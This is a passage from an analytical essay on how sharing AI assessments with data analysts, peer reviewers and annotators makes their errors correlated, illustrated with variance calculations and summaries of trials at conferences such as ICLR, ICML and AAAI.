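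The trial also did not compare the agent with a human colleague. A capable human assistant who wrote all the code and argued for one side might have been just as influential, in which case the result would be more about delegation than AI. But human assistants would differ in their preferences, whereas many analysts may use the same model. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. They warn that when many teams use such an agent, "apparent consensus may then reflect the model's priors rather than independent judgment".

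Human analysts bring their own preferences too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many teams analysed the same data on immigration and support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their estimates differed. This is not ideal, but readers could at least see from the disagreement that the answer depended on the analyst. Telling an agent the analyst's beliefs may not restore that variety, since giving two coding agents an anti-immigration belief had no detectable effect on their estimates.

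### An investigator that also advises

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the results. The trial divided the work this way, but the agent also advised on the analyst's decisions, and nothing controlled what passed between the two roles. A grant reviewer who sees a model's score can still read the proposal herself. The analysts had the raw data and could write code, but if they relied on the agent to explore the data, most of what they knew about it came from the same agent whose advice they had to judge.

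The results also suggest that withholding the agent's final recommendation would not have made the analysts independent. Most of the agent's influence seems to have come from earlier choices that looked like technical preparation, and the recommendation had a smaller, less certain effect. An organisation that lets a model investigate but not recommend could therefore leave the larger influence in place, unless it also divides up the choices made during the investigation.

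Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before offering their own. The trial tested neither remedy. Asking first might help the many participants who hadn't stated a view when the agent spoke. But participants who had taken a side often gave it up when the agent disagreed, so asking first may not be enough.

A second analyst who checked the finished report for errors would not notice the agent's influence, because neither option was an error. To detect it, she would have to redo the analysis with the other options. Four choices with two options each give 16 estimates, which a coding agent could produce quickly. The board could then see whether its decision depended on the coin flips.

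## Peer reviewers given a machine assessment of the manuscript

Journals guard against one person's mistakes by sending each manuscript to two or more reviewers, who are unlikely to make all the same ones. If the editor sends every reviewer the same machine report, each review may improve, but the reviewers' mistakes will probably become more alike, so the editor could learn less from the reviews as a set.

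### What another reviewer adds

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which suggest that other reviewers would have reached a different decision on about half the accepted papers. It argues that when an editor combines the views of reviewers with different expertise, their errors partly cancel, whereas models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors.

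How much cancels depends on how closely the errors are related. Suppose *n* reviewers score a manuscript, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their scores then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

The variance of the reviewers' average error is the sum of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by *n*². If the errors are uncorrelated, this equals σ²/*n*, so using three reviewers cuts the variance to a third. If the errors are identical, it stays at σ² for any number of reviewers.

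If three independent reviewers each have an error variance of 100, or a typical error of 10 points, their average has an error variance of 33. A shared machine report might cut each reviewer's variance to 60 but raise the correlation between their errors to 0.5, which would give the average a variance of 40. The panel's typical error would then rise from 5.8 points to 6.3, even though each reviewer's would fall from 10 to 7.7.

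Sharing the report does harm only above a certain correlation, and that threshold is higher for smaller panels. With these variances, it is one third for a panel of three and two thirds for a pair. At a correlation of 0.5, the report that made the panel of three worse would improve a pair, cutting the variance of their average from 50 to 45.

This can happen even when each reviewer uses the report sensibly. The same figures arise if the machine's score has an error variance of 147 and each reviewer moves 45 per cent of the way towards it, which is close to the best weight of about 40 per cent for a reviewer whose score would stand alone. But when all three reviewers do this, the machine's score makes up 45 per cent of the panel's average, while the best weight is about 18 per cent. If the editor withheld the report from the reviewers and averaged the machine's score with their three independent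 scores, the variance would be 28, which is lower than if the editor shared the report or had none.

The comparison changes when the machine is more accurate. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better, on every measure they could construct, than human reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. If the machine's score had an error variance of only 20 and reviewers weighted it correctly, sharing it with them would cut the panel's variance from 33 to 15. Withholding it from reviewers and then weighting all four scores correctly would lower the variance slightly further, to 12.5, but a plain average of the four would have a variance of 20. The editor therefore needs some idea of how accurate the machine's scores are, and a better review doesn't necessarily come with a more accurate score.

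### Report to neither, one or both

Reviewers score a manuscript, but they also choose which parts of it to examine. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, analyses how an editor with two reviewers should use a machine assessment when it can affect that choice. The editor can read the assessment directly, so a reviewer is useful for what she adds to it.

Gans argues that if both reviewers see the assessment, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate the same areas and share the same blind spots. Some of this could happen even if the assessment were entirely accurate. Given a correct list of three statistical problems, both reviewers might concentrate on the statistics and neither might ask whether the theory makes sense.

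If neither reviewer sees the machine's report, their work stays independent, but they lose any help it could have given them. Giving the report to only one reviewer can keep their work independent while still providing that help to one of them. The table applies the earlier variances to a pair of reviewers. Its figures are illustrative and are not Gans's own. They assume that the two reviewers' errors are related only if both see the report.

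| Who sees the report | Error variance of the pair's average | Average squared gap between their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 200 |
| One | 40 | 160 |
| Both | 45 | 60 |

In this example, giving the report to one reviewer is best and giving it to neither is worst. But an editor who gave it to neither and averaged the machine's score with the reviewers' scores would get a variance of 39, about the same as giving it to one. If the report only shifts a reviewer's score, the editor may as well withhold it from the reviewers and do the averaging. Giving it to a reviewer is worthwhile if it helps her find things that neither she nor the machine would have found alone. For instance, it might flag a suspicious step in a proof, and she might then construct a counterexample.

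A machine assessment could also lead a reviewer to put in less effort. In *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), another economic model of peer review, reviewers choose between making an effort and submitting an AI-assisted report, and the journal can end up with more reports but less information. For Gans, the best policy depends on how the assessment affects reviewers' effort and the questions they investigate. It also depends on whether reviewers comply, what it costs to monitor them, and whether the journal can keep their identities and correspondence confidential.

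### Reports that arrive after the reviews

An editor could wait until both reviews are in before running the machine assessment, so that it can't influence the reviewers' scores. But Gans points out that it can still change what reviewers investigate if they know in advance which issues it will check.

Rousseau (2026) says in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* that the American Economic Association's journals will use an AI tool called Refine to look for technical mistakes in papers that have received, or are under serious consideration for, an invitation to revise and resubmit. Authors receive the feedback and decide which suggestions to act on. The journals won't use Refine to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk, but any referee who has read the announcement knows that software may check the technical details later.

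If referees leave technical checks to the software, the harm depends on how many errors it misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Suppose a referee would catch 40 per cent of such errors, whether or not the software caught them. The referee and the best system would together catch about 83 per cent, but only 71 per cent if the referee left these checks to the software.

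Referees might use the time saved to look for things that software tends to miss. Every system in Litvak's study missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. A journal could therefore ask referees to concentrate on what a paper leaves out. But the benchmark doesn't show how often the systems raise false alarms, and checking these could use up the time saved.

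Authors can also adapt. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) argues that applicants can eventually learn to pass any rule-based check an institution runs, so a tool's accuracy in trials may not last once everyone can use it. An author who has already run the journal's tool and fixed everything it flagged will get a clean report, and the editor will learn little from it about the problems the tool can't detect.

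### Reviewers who already use private tools

An editor who withholds the machine report may still receive reviews that a machine has influenced. In a survey after the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 22.5 per cent of the reviewers working under a ban on language models said they had used one (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The true share may be higher, because people who break a rule are probably less willing to answer questions about it.

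Two reviewers who privately consult the same chatbot belong in the table's bottom row, even though the editor thinks they are in the top one. In that case, Gans argues, sharing an official assessment can improve peer review if it partly replaces private tools that make similar errors. Giving it to only one reviewer may still be better than giving it to both or neither.

Suppose that both reviewers use the same chatbot and the variance of their average score is 45. The editor then gives one of them an equally accurate report from a different system, and she stops using the chatbot. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, the variance falls to 30. It falls by less if she also keeps using the chatbot. If both reviewers switch to the editor's report, they share a source again and the variance returns to 45.

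Different systems' errors are partly related. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals, discusses redundancy across its three AI reviewers. Litvak found that models were only partly correlated in what they caught, and that all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. An editor might therefore gain by choosing a system that few reviewers use, even if it is slightly less accurate than the popular one.

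UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* summarises research arguing that journals should replace hidden AI use with official workflows that keep people in control. With an official workflow, the editor would at least know which machine had influenced which review. But if every reviewer received the same output, the reviews still wouldn't be independent.

Gans, in *what to do about ai referee reports*, proposes another remedy, in which the editor generates a machine report and then uses a language model to identify what each referee's review adds to it. This could expose a referee who only pasted the manuscript into a chatbot, but it could also undervalue one who independently found a flaw that the machine reported. Her agreement is useful evidence that the flaw is real, particularly if the machine often raises false alarms.

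### Testing a policy through disagreement

Journals rarely know a manuscript's true quality, so Gans suggests that they randomly vary who receives the machine assessment, then compare how much reviewers disagree at each level of sharing. This works because subtracting one reviewer's score from another's cancels out the manuscript's true quality.

Reviewers who see the report may disagree less because they have become more accurate or because they are now making the same mistakes. In the table, the average squared gap between two reviewers' scores falls from 200 when neither sees the report to 60 when both do. Two independent reviewers with error variances of 30 would also have an average squared gap of 60, but the variance of their average would be 15, compared with 45 for two reviewers who both see the report.

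Pairs in which only one reviewer sees the report can separate these explanations. In the simplest case, reviewers' errors are unrelated unless both see it, and the average squared gap between unrelated reviewers is the sum of their error variances. A squared gap of 200 when neither sees the report implies a variance of 100 each. A squared gap of 160 in the mixed pairs then implies a variance of 60 for the reviewer who sees it. If errors were still unrelated when both see it, the squared gap would be 120. It is only 60, and the shortfall of 60 is twice the covariance of their errors, so the covariance is 30 and the correlation is 30/60, or 0.5.

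Human reviewers may overlap in some ways, such as a shared weakness for fluent writing. As long as that overlap is the same in mixed pairs as in pairs without the report, the calculation still measures how much overlap the report adds. Errors that every reviewer makes, with or without the report, cancel out along with the manuscript's quality, so the test can help an editor choose a policy but can't show how accurate the reviews are.

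Secret use of private tools is a bigger problem. If a fifth of the reviewers meant to have no report use a chatbot, the comparison group is no longer independent of machines. The journal also has to record scores before reviewers see each other's, since discussion reduces disagreement too. And scores don't capture everything Gans's argument is about. Two reviewers might both give a paper 60 after examining different parts of it, which is more useful to the editor than two 60s based on the same paragraph. Comparing the problems the reviewers raise would help tell these cases apart.

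The test also needs many manuscripts, because squared differences vary a lot. With the figures in the table and normally distributed errors, a journal would need about 640 manuscripts in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shared error. To show that giving the report to one reviewer is better than giving it to both, it would need about 15,000 in each group. Only the largest conferences handle close to that many, so most journals would have to pool their results or accept a less precise answer.

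### Randomised trials at conferences

No conference seems to have run Gans's test, but two have randomised other kinds of AI assistance. In 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) emailed reviewers optional AI suggestions for making their reviews clearer, more specific or more professional, after they had submitted their initial versions. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who wrote that a paper might not suit the conference and was prompted by the tool to give reasons.

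Chen and colleagues summarise the trial, which covered more than 20,000 reviews and sent AI-generated suggestions on 43 per cent of them. Reviewers revised about a quarter of the reviews, which made them clearer and more informative, and authors and reviewers engaged with each other more. The tool commented only on the reviews, so it gave reviewers no score or verdict on the manuscript to anchor on. The trial is good evidence that reviewers will accept help with writing after they have formed a view, but little evidence of how they would respond if the tool recommended a score for the paper.

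The ICML 2026 experiment is more informative about scores. The conference had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. For a subset of the papers and reviewers, the organisers randomly assigned either a conservative policy that banned language models or a permissive one that allowed limited assistance. Dudík reports that the policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions, but that reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer.

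Those figures measure the effect of the policy, and the effect of using a model could be larger. If, say, 60 per cent of reviewers used one under the permissive policy and 22.5 per cent did under the ban, use differed by only 37.5 percentage points. The effect on reviewers who used a model because the policy let them would then be about 2.7 times the measured difference. The effect on scores would probably still be small, because the measured difference was near zero, but the effect on length would be around 15 to 19 per cent.

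However, an average effect near zero doesn't show that reviewers stayed independent, because opposite shifts can cancel out. ICML also let reviewers choose their own tools and prompts, so they didn't all receive the same report. Comparing how much reviewers disagreed under each policy would be a useful next step. But without pairs that had one reviewer under each policy, the organisers couldn't tell whether lower disagreement came from greater accuracy or from more similar mistakes.

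### Surveys and observational data

The evidence from the largest deployment of machine reviews so far consists mainly of opinions about them. King and Worthington report that the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey in which authors, reviewers and senior committee members compared the two kinds of review on nine criteria. Respondents mostly found the AI reviews useful. They thought the AI reviews raised points a person would have had difficulty catching but missed others a person would probably have caught.

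That pattern is encouraging, because a machine that makes different mistakes from people can add information even if it is no more accurate than they are. But the people who chose to respond to the survey may have been unusually interested in AI, and they knew which reviews a machine had written. Every paper sent for full review got an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether the AI reviews changed human scores.

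Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received suggestions from the ICLR feedback tool. Reviewers thought its comments were relevant but doubted their substantive value. They welcomed help with clarity and resisted suggestions that seemed to challenge their authority to evaluate the paper. This resistance doesn't rule out anchoring, because people often don't notice what has influenced them. A reviewer who resists a machine's criticism could also be ignoring a good point.

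The evidence on how ordinary use of language models affects review scores is observational. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and counted a text as LLM-assisted if the share was above 15 per cent. At ICLR, assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews did, by 0.25 points for papers without detected assistance and 0.63 points for assisted papers.

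Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written with a model's help appeared to favour machine-written papers because those reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the papers written with a model's help were weak. The apparent favouritism disappeared once they controlled for quality. Reviews written entirely by a model barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, and people who used a model as an aid were much less lenient than those fully generated reviews.

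Sharma and colleagues also compared assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received both. This controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who are short of time may be more likely to use a model and also more reluctant to write a harsh review, in which case the model isn't the cause of the leniency. The method also detects only machine-written text, so a reviewer who asked a chatbot for its verdict, adopted it and wrote the review in her own words would count as unassisted.

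Scores also varied less in assisted reviews. For papers without detected assistance, the standard deviation was 1.55 points in assisted reviews and 1.74 in unassisted ones. This could distort a disagreement test, because if a machine report makes reviewers hedge towards the middle of the scale, pairs who have both seen it will disagree less, and the calculation will count some of that bunching as shared error. But bunching does little harm if reviewers still rank papers in the right order and the editor can spread the scores out again.

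Metareviews, in which a senior reviewer sums up the reviews and recommends a decision, showed a different pattern. When reviewers' scores were equivalent, LLM-assisted metareviews were more likely to recommend acceptance than unassisted ones, while metareviews written entirely by a model tended to be harsher. Sharma and colleagues infer that senior reviewers weren't simply handing the decision to the model. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the model influenced them. They may have decided first and been more willing to let a model write up an acceptance than a rejection, because a disappointed author will read a rejection more critically.

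### Will reviewers revise their own scores?

A journal could ask for a score before showing the machine report, as ICLR did with its feedback on reviews. This preserves an independent opinion, but reviewers will benefit from the report only if they are willing to change a score they have already given. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, the trial by Ryan Liu and colleagues, cites evidence that only 9.8 per cent of reviews changed score after authors replied at NeurIPS 2016, and 13 per cent at a 2018 computational linguistics conference. But many of the replies may have been unconvincing.

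To test whether reviewers anchor on their own scores, Liu and colleagues needed an author reply that clearly improved the paper. They asked 108 researchers with recent computer science publications to review a fake paper for a mock conference. The control group saw an animated graph in which the paper's method improved ratings by 0.4 points, from 2.21 on a five-point scale. The second group saw a frozen frame of the graph that showed an improvement of only 0.02. After the second group submitted their reviews, Liu's team told them that a technical error had frozen the graph, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores.

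Reviewers who had seen the frozen graph initially gave lower scores than the control group. A randomly chosen control reviewer had a 64 per cent chance of scoring the paper's evaluation higher than a reviewer who had seen the graph, and a 59 per cent chance of giving a higher overall score, counting ties as half. If reviewers anchor on their first scores, the revised scores should have stayed below the control group's. After the revisions, the chances were 49 and 50 per cent, about what we would expect if both groups gave the same scores. The trial found no significant evidence of anchoring.

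The study could have missed a moderate amount of anchoring. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95 per cent interval around 50 per cent runs from roughly 39 to 61 on the overall score, which includes the original 59. On the evaluation score, it runs from about 38 to 60 and excludes the original 64, so reviewers clearly moved away from their starting point, though they may have adjusted slightly too little.

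The correction was also unusually easy to accept. Liu and colleagues blamed a technical fault so that reviewers wouldn't punish the authors for a mistake, which also gave reviewers no reason to feel embarrassed about their first scores. A machine report that a reviewer has misread a proof is less comfortable to receive, and it may be wrong. The veterinary radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment rarely changed it when the two conflicted. But reviewers do sometimes respond to disagreement alone. In an experiment cited by Liu and colleagues, 47 per cent changed their scores after seeing those of fictitious other reviewers.

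If reviewers revise their scores after reading the same machine report, their errors become correlated again. In the example with three reviewers, averaging their first scores with the machine's gives an error variance of 28, while averaging their revised scores gives 40. The editor should therefore keep the first scores and treat a revision as a reason to check any new flaw or strength the reviewer cites. Keeping the first scores may currently require a change of software. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only final ratings because OpenReview, which hosts the reviews they studied, overwrites the original ones.

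## People who check or correct a model's ratings

Companies and researchers often need thousands of small judgements, such as whether a chatbot's answer is accurate or what a quote is about. To save time, they may have a model label every item and pay people to confirm or correct each label. People who work this way may never form their own judgement, whereas a peer reviewer can score a manuscript before seeing the model's report.

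The organisation may then use the reviewers' labels to measure the model's accuracy or to train its successor. If those labels lean towards the model's, the measurement will overstate the model's accuracy, and the successor will learn the model's errors.

### What happens to 100 items

Suppose a company has a model give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 chatbot answers, and 70 of the verdicts are right. A reviewer working alone would be right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the model was right. If she sees the model's verdicts first, she keeps 68 of the 70 correct ones but changes only 12 of the 30 wrong ones, so she still ends up with 80 correct labels. The company also uses her labels to test a rival model, which is right on 75 of the answers and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first model or the reviewer.

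| | Reviewer works alone | Reviewer confirms or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80 | 80 |
| Labels that match the first model's | 62 | 86 |
| Labels that match the rival's | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong labels that repeat the first model's errors | 6 | 18 |

The labels the annotator made alone understate both models' accuracy, because her own mistakes count against the models, but they rank the two correctly. The corrected labels put the first model's accuracy at 86 per cent, 16 points too high, and rank it far ahead of the better model.

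The company can also adjust for ordinary mistakes in independent labels. If the labels are right with probability *q*, a model with true accuracy *a* will match them at a rate of *m* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*), which rearranges to

*a* = (*m* + *q* − 1)/(2*q* − 1).

When *q* is 0.8, the formula correctly converts match rates of 62 and 65 per cent into accuracies of 70 and 75 per cent. But it converts a match rate of 86 per cent into an impossible accuracy of 110 per cent, because it assumes that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the model's.

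The corrected labels are also worse for training than labels made from scratch, even though they are equally accurate. *Bias in the Loop* cites a 2010 finding that people's errors are more systematic when they correct machine labels. A new model can learn systematic errors more easily than scattered ones.

The company can't learn much from a low correction rate either. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* says the cause may be an accurate model or careless reviewers, and recommends finding out who was right when they disagree. In a study it cites, human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between an AI and people extracting hospital quality measures from records. But in the example, settling the 14 disagreements correctly would fix only the two that the reviewer got wrong, and would raise the model's apparent accuracy to 88 per cent. The 18 errors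 that the reviewer and the model share are among the 86 agreements. To find them, the company would have to recheck a random sample of agreements with the model's verdicts hidden, and about one in five would be wrong.

Circularity can arise without any human reviewers. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, studied search systems from a 2024 evaluation run by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). They reordered each system's results using Umbrela, which uses a language model to judge how relevant a document is. This improved the results, as judged by human assessors. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems got more than 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 under the human labels. The gap was visible because the assessors hadn't started from Umbrela's labels.

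### Suggested labels on subjective tasks

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in an experiment with 410 people. In the main part, participants labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions, using 20 themes such as family influence or mistrust. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some participants worked without suggestions. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either in a list or already highlighted on the form. Some of the lists came with a note that the themes were from AI.

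People working alone endorsed 40 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions by majority vote, and people who saw the suggestions endorsed 81 to 87 per cent. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and surplus labels, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The score for Llama, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its suggestions. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the higher scores came from the change in the human labels.

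The suggestions also changed the findings about New Yorkers' motives for vaccination. Without suggestions, people applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, making it the rarest personal motive. With GPT-4's suggestions shown in a list, people applied it to 19 quotes, and it tied for second most common.

People didn't work faster with GPT-4's suggestions. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote with them and 54 without, though some of the extra time went to answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, they felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on the test questions the researchers mixed in.

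This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked, and unaided annotators often disagreed about these quotes, so a second unaided group might also have matched the first one poorly. But agreement between annotators, which researchers often treat as a sign of reliability, means little once they have all seen the same suggestions. All five annotators endorsed 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 38 per cent when the form highlighted them.

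Some evidence suggests that moving towards the model's label can improve human labels. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), human assessors judged whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence. They matched GPT-4o's label 56 per cent of the time when they worked from scratch and 72 per cent when they could see it. The two conditions covered different topics, which may explain part of the gap. Another person reassessed 537 randomly sampled cases and agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors. In one comparison, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the assessors. Both figures are low, so this person's labels are weak evidence about who was right.

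A model can help catch omissions even when people label first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators identified characteristics of speakers in several languages and saw the model's labels only after making their initial judgements. The model's labels included some that the annotators had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who complained that something didn't look vegetarian.

### Judging before and after seeing the machine's verdict

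Recording a judgement before seeing the model's rating keeps that judgement independent, but it may not protect the final decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people from Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to either guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each case, correctly for the first two and incorrectly for the third.

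The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to see the AI's rating first. These participants confirmed or changed it, then gave their own rating while the AI's rating was hidden. The other 74 gave their own rating first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it.

On the third case, 66 per cent of people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating were correct, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the rating first. Once the people who judged first had seen the rating, the share who were correct fell to 43 per cent. That was not significantly different from the 34 per cent of the other group who were correct when they confirmed or changed the rating.

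Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the AI's wrong answer, and 58 gave the correct one, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". The wrong answer seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them. An organisation that only counts how often its staff confirm the AI's answer could easily miss this.

In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine clearer cases, three of which the AI got wrong, and gave their own ratings from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong about an innocent defendant, people who had not seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who had seen it put it at 28. When the AI was wrong about a guilty defendant, people who had not seen its rating averaged 80, and people who had seen it averaged 71. The order again made little difference to decisions made with the AI's rating on screen. Of the people who judged first, 31 per cent got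 all three cases the AI got wrong right, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw the AI's rating first.

Correct ratings helped in the first experiment. Of the people who saw the AI first, 63 per cent judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35 per cent of those judging alone. But the second experiment showed no significant benefit, perhaps because its cases were easier and left less room for improvement.

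People can be misled by bad advice even on easy tasks. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells. In the first phase, those working alone misclassified 4 per cent of the patterns that a simulated AI got wrong, while those with the AI's help misclassified about a third of them.

The veterinary radiologists who first recorded their own diagnosis held on to it more firmly than Agudo's participants did, possibly because they were experts. Agudo and colleagues recommend having people judge first, using the AI for a second opinion, and having someone else examine the disagreements. A company testing its model could do the same, but it should compare the model with people's first answers, not their final ones.

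### Which errors people correct

Rejecting a label often takes more work than confirming it. In *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment with emissions tables, half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also changed fewer correct entries. Overall accuracy was 68 per cent with the extra work and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

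Participants corrected 82 per cent of typing errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they corrected only 31 per cent of the errors they could recognise only by understanding the task's rules. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is misleading is more like applying those rules than spotting a swapped digit.

*Putting a human in the loop* describes an experiment in which people monitored an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed. They adjusted 60 per cent of the estimates with the largest errors, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, and 64 per cent of the rest. Their adjustments to the worst estimates were also smaller (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). People who don't know the true value may not notice when an estimate is far from it.

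Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for the same problem in tasks that matter for overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a model has lied or an agent's plan is unsafe. They took the most common answer from three raters on each of 3,957 questions. Unaided raters got 62.5 per cent right, and raters who saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, with a short reason for each, got 61.7 per cent. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, unaided raters got 36.7 per cent right and assisted raters got 20.6 per cent. This comparison is observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the difference.

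Showing raters alternatives didn't solve the problem. On questions about lying where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11 per cent of the raters who picked a candidate picked the right one. Shi and colleagues had shuffled the candidates and hidden Sonnet's ranking, so the raters can't have been deferring to its top answer. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing reason, or the raters may have been prone to the same mistake as Sonnet.

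### Evidence without the verdict

Reviewers might judge more independently if they saw the evidence a model had found without its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their raters judged the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

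The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, while individual unaided raters averaged 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3 per cent. Using the raters' majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

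They then gave nine groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output and compared them with a group that had no help. On the 280 difficult sentences, only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence scored 79.3 per cent and unaided raters scored 71.3. When it was wrong, raters with the evidence scored 64.0 per cent and unaided raters 61.5, which did not differ significantly.

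Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86 per cent, or 84 per cent if they also saw its confidence. But both groups did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and neither improved significantly overall. Raters who saw only the verdict and the AI's confidence also relied on it too much. For the verdict alone, the drop was not significant, but the results were close to the usual threshold, so they don't show that a bare verdict is safe.

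Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This avoided overreliance, but it also didn't help raters when the AI was right. Many raters may have ignored the text because there was about twice as much of it as in any other condition.

These results apply to sentences that were difficult for the AI, where its verdicts were often wrong. A company that sends people only the cases where its model has low confidence therefore has a particularly good reason to hide the model's verdict from them.

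The benefit of showing evidence may not last. In a follow-up round, majority votes by raters who saw evidence were right on 84.5 per cent of the difficult sentences, which raised the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3 per cent. But that round was open to people who had taken part before, so practice probably explains some of the gain. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and evidence no longer gave a detectable benefit on the difficult sentences. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall.

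Labels from raters who see only the evidence are also not fully independent of the AI. The AI chose the quotations, so if its search misses a source that contradicts the sentence, the rater may miss it too. To measure the fact-checker's accuracy, DeepMind would still need some raters to do their own searches.

### People choose the facts, the model finds them

Laura Dietz argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that having people label a test set without any help from the model also works badly when the criteria are complex. A person who has to give a long answer a single score may overlook relevant information or interpret the instructions differently from other labelers.

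A reviewer's standards may also change as she works. Dietz cites research by Shankar and colleagues (2024) on "criteria drift", in which people refine their criteria while grading, and some criteria depend on the answers they see. Suppose she is grading a shop chatbot's replies to questions about refunds. The eleventh reply mentions a 30-day deadline, and she realises that every good reply should. If she starts deducting marks for leaving it out, her first ten scores follow a different standard from the rest.

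Confirming or correcting a model's scores might make an evaluator more consistent, but partly by replacing her standard with the model's. Dietz goes too far in citing Agudo and colleagues as evidence that this usually leads to "blind agreement", since only a sixth of the participants in Agudo's first experiment endorsed the AI's wrong answer. Accuracy did fall in that experiment, though.

Dietz proposes a different division of work, in which people decide which pieces of information ("nuggets") a good answer needs and the model checks whether each answer contains them. For the refund question, the reviewer might list the 30-day deadline, the need for a receipt and the refund to the original card. The model could then look for these three facts in thousands of replies. The reviewer decides what matters without seeing the model's scores, and each match is easy to check because the model can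 quote the relevant words.

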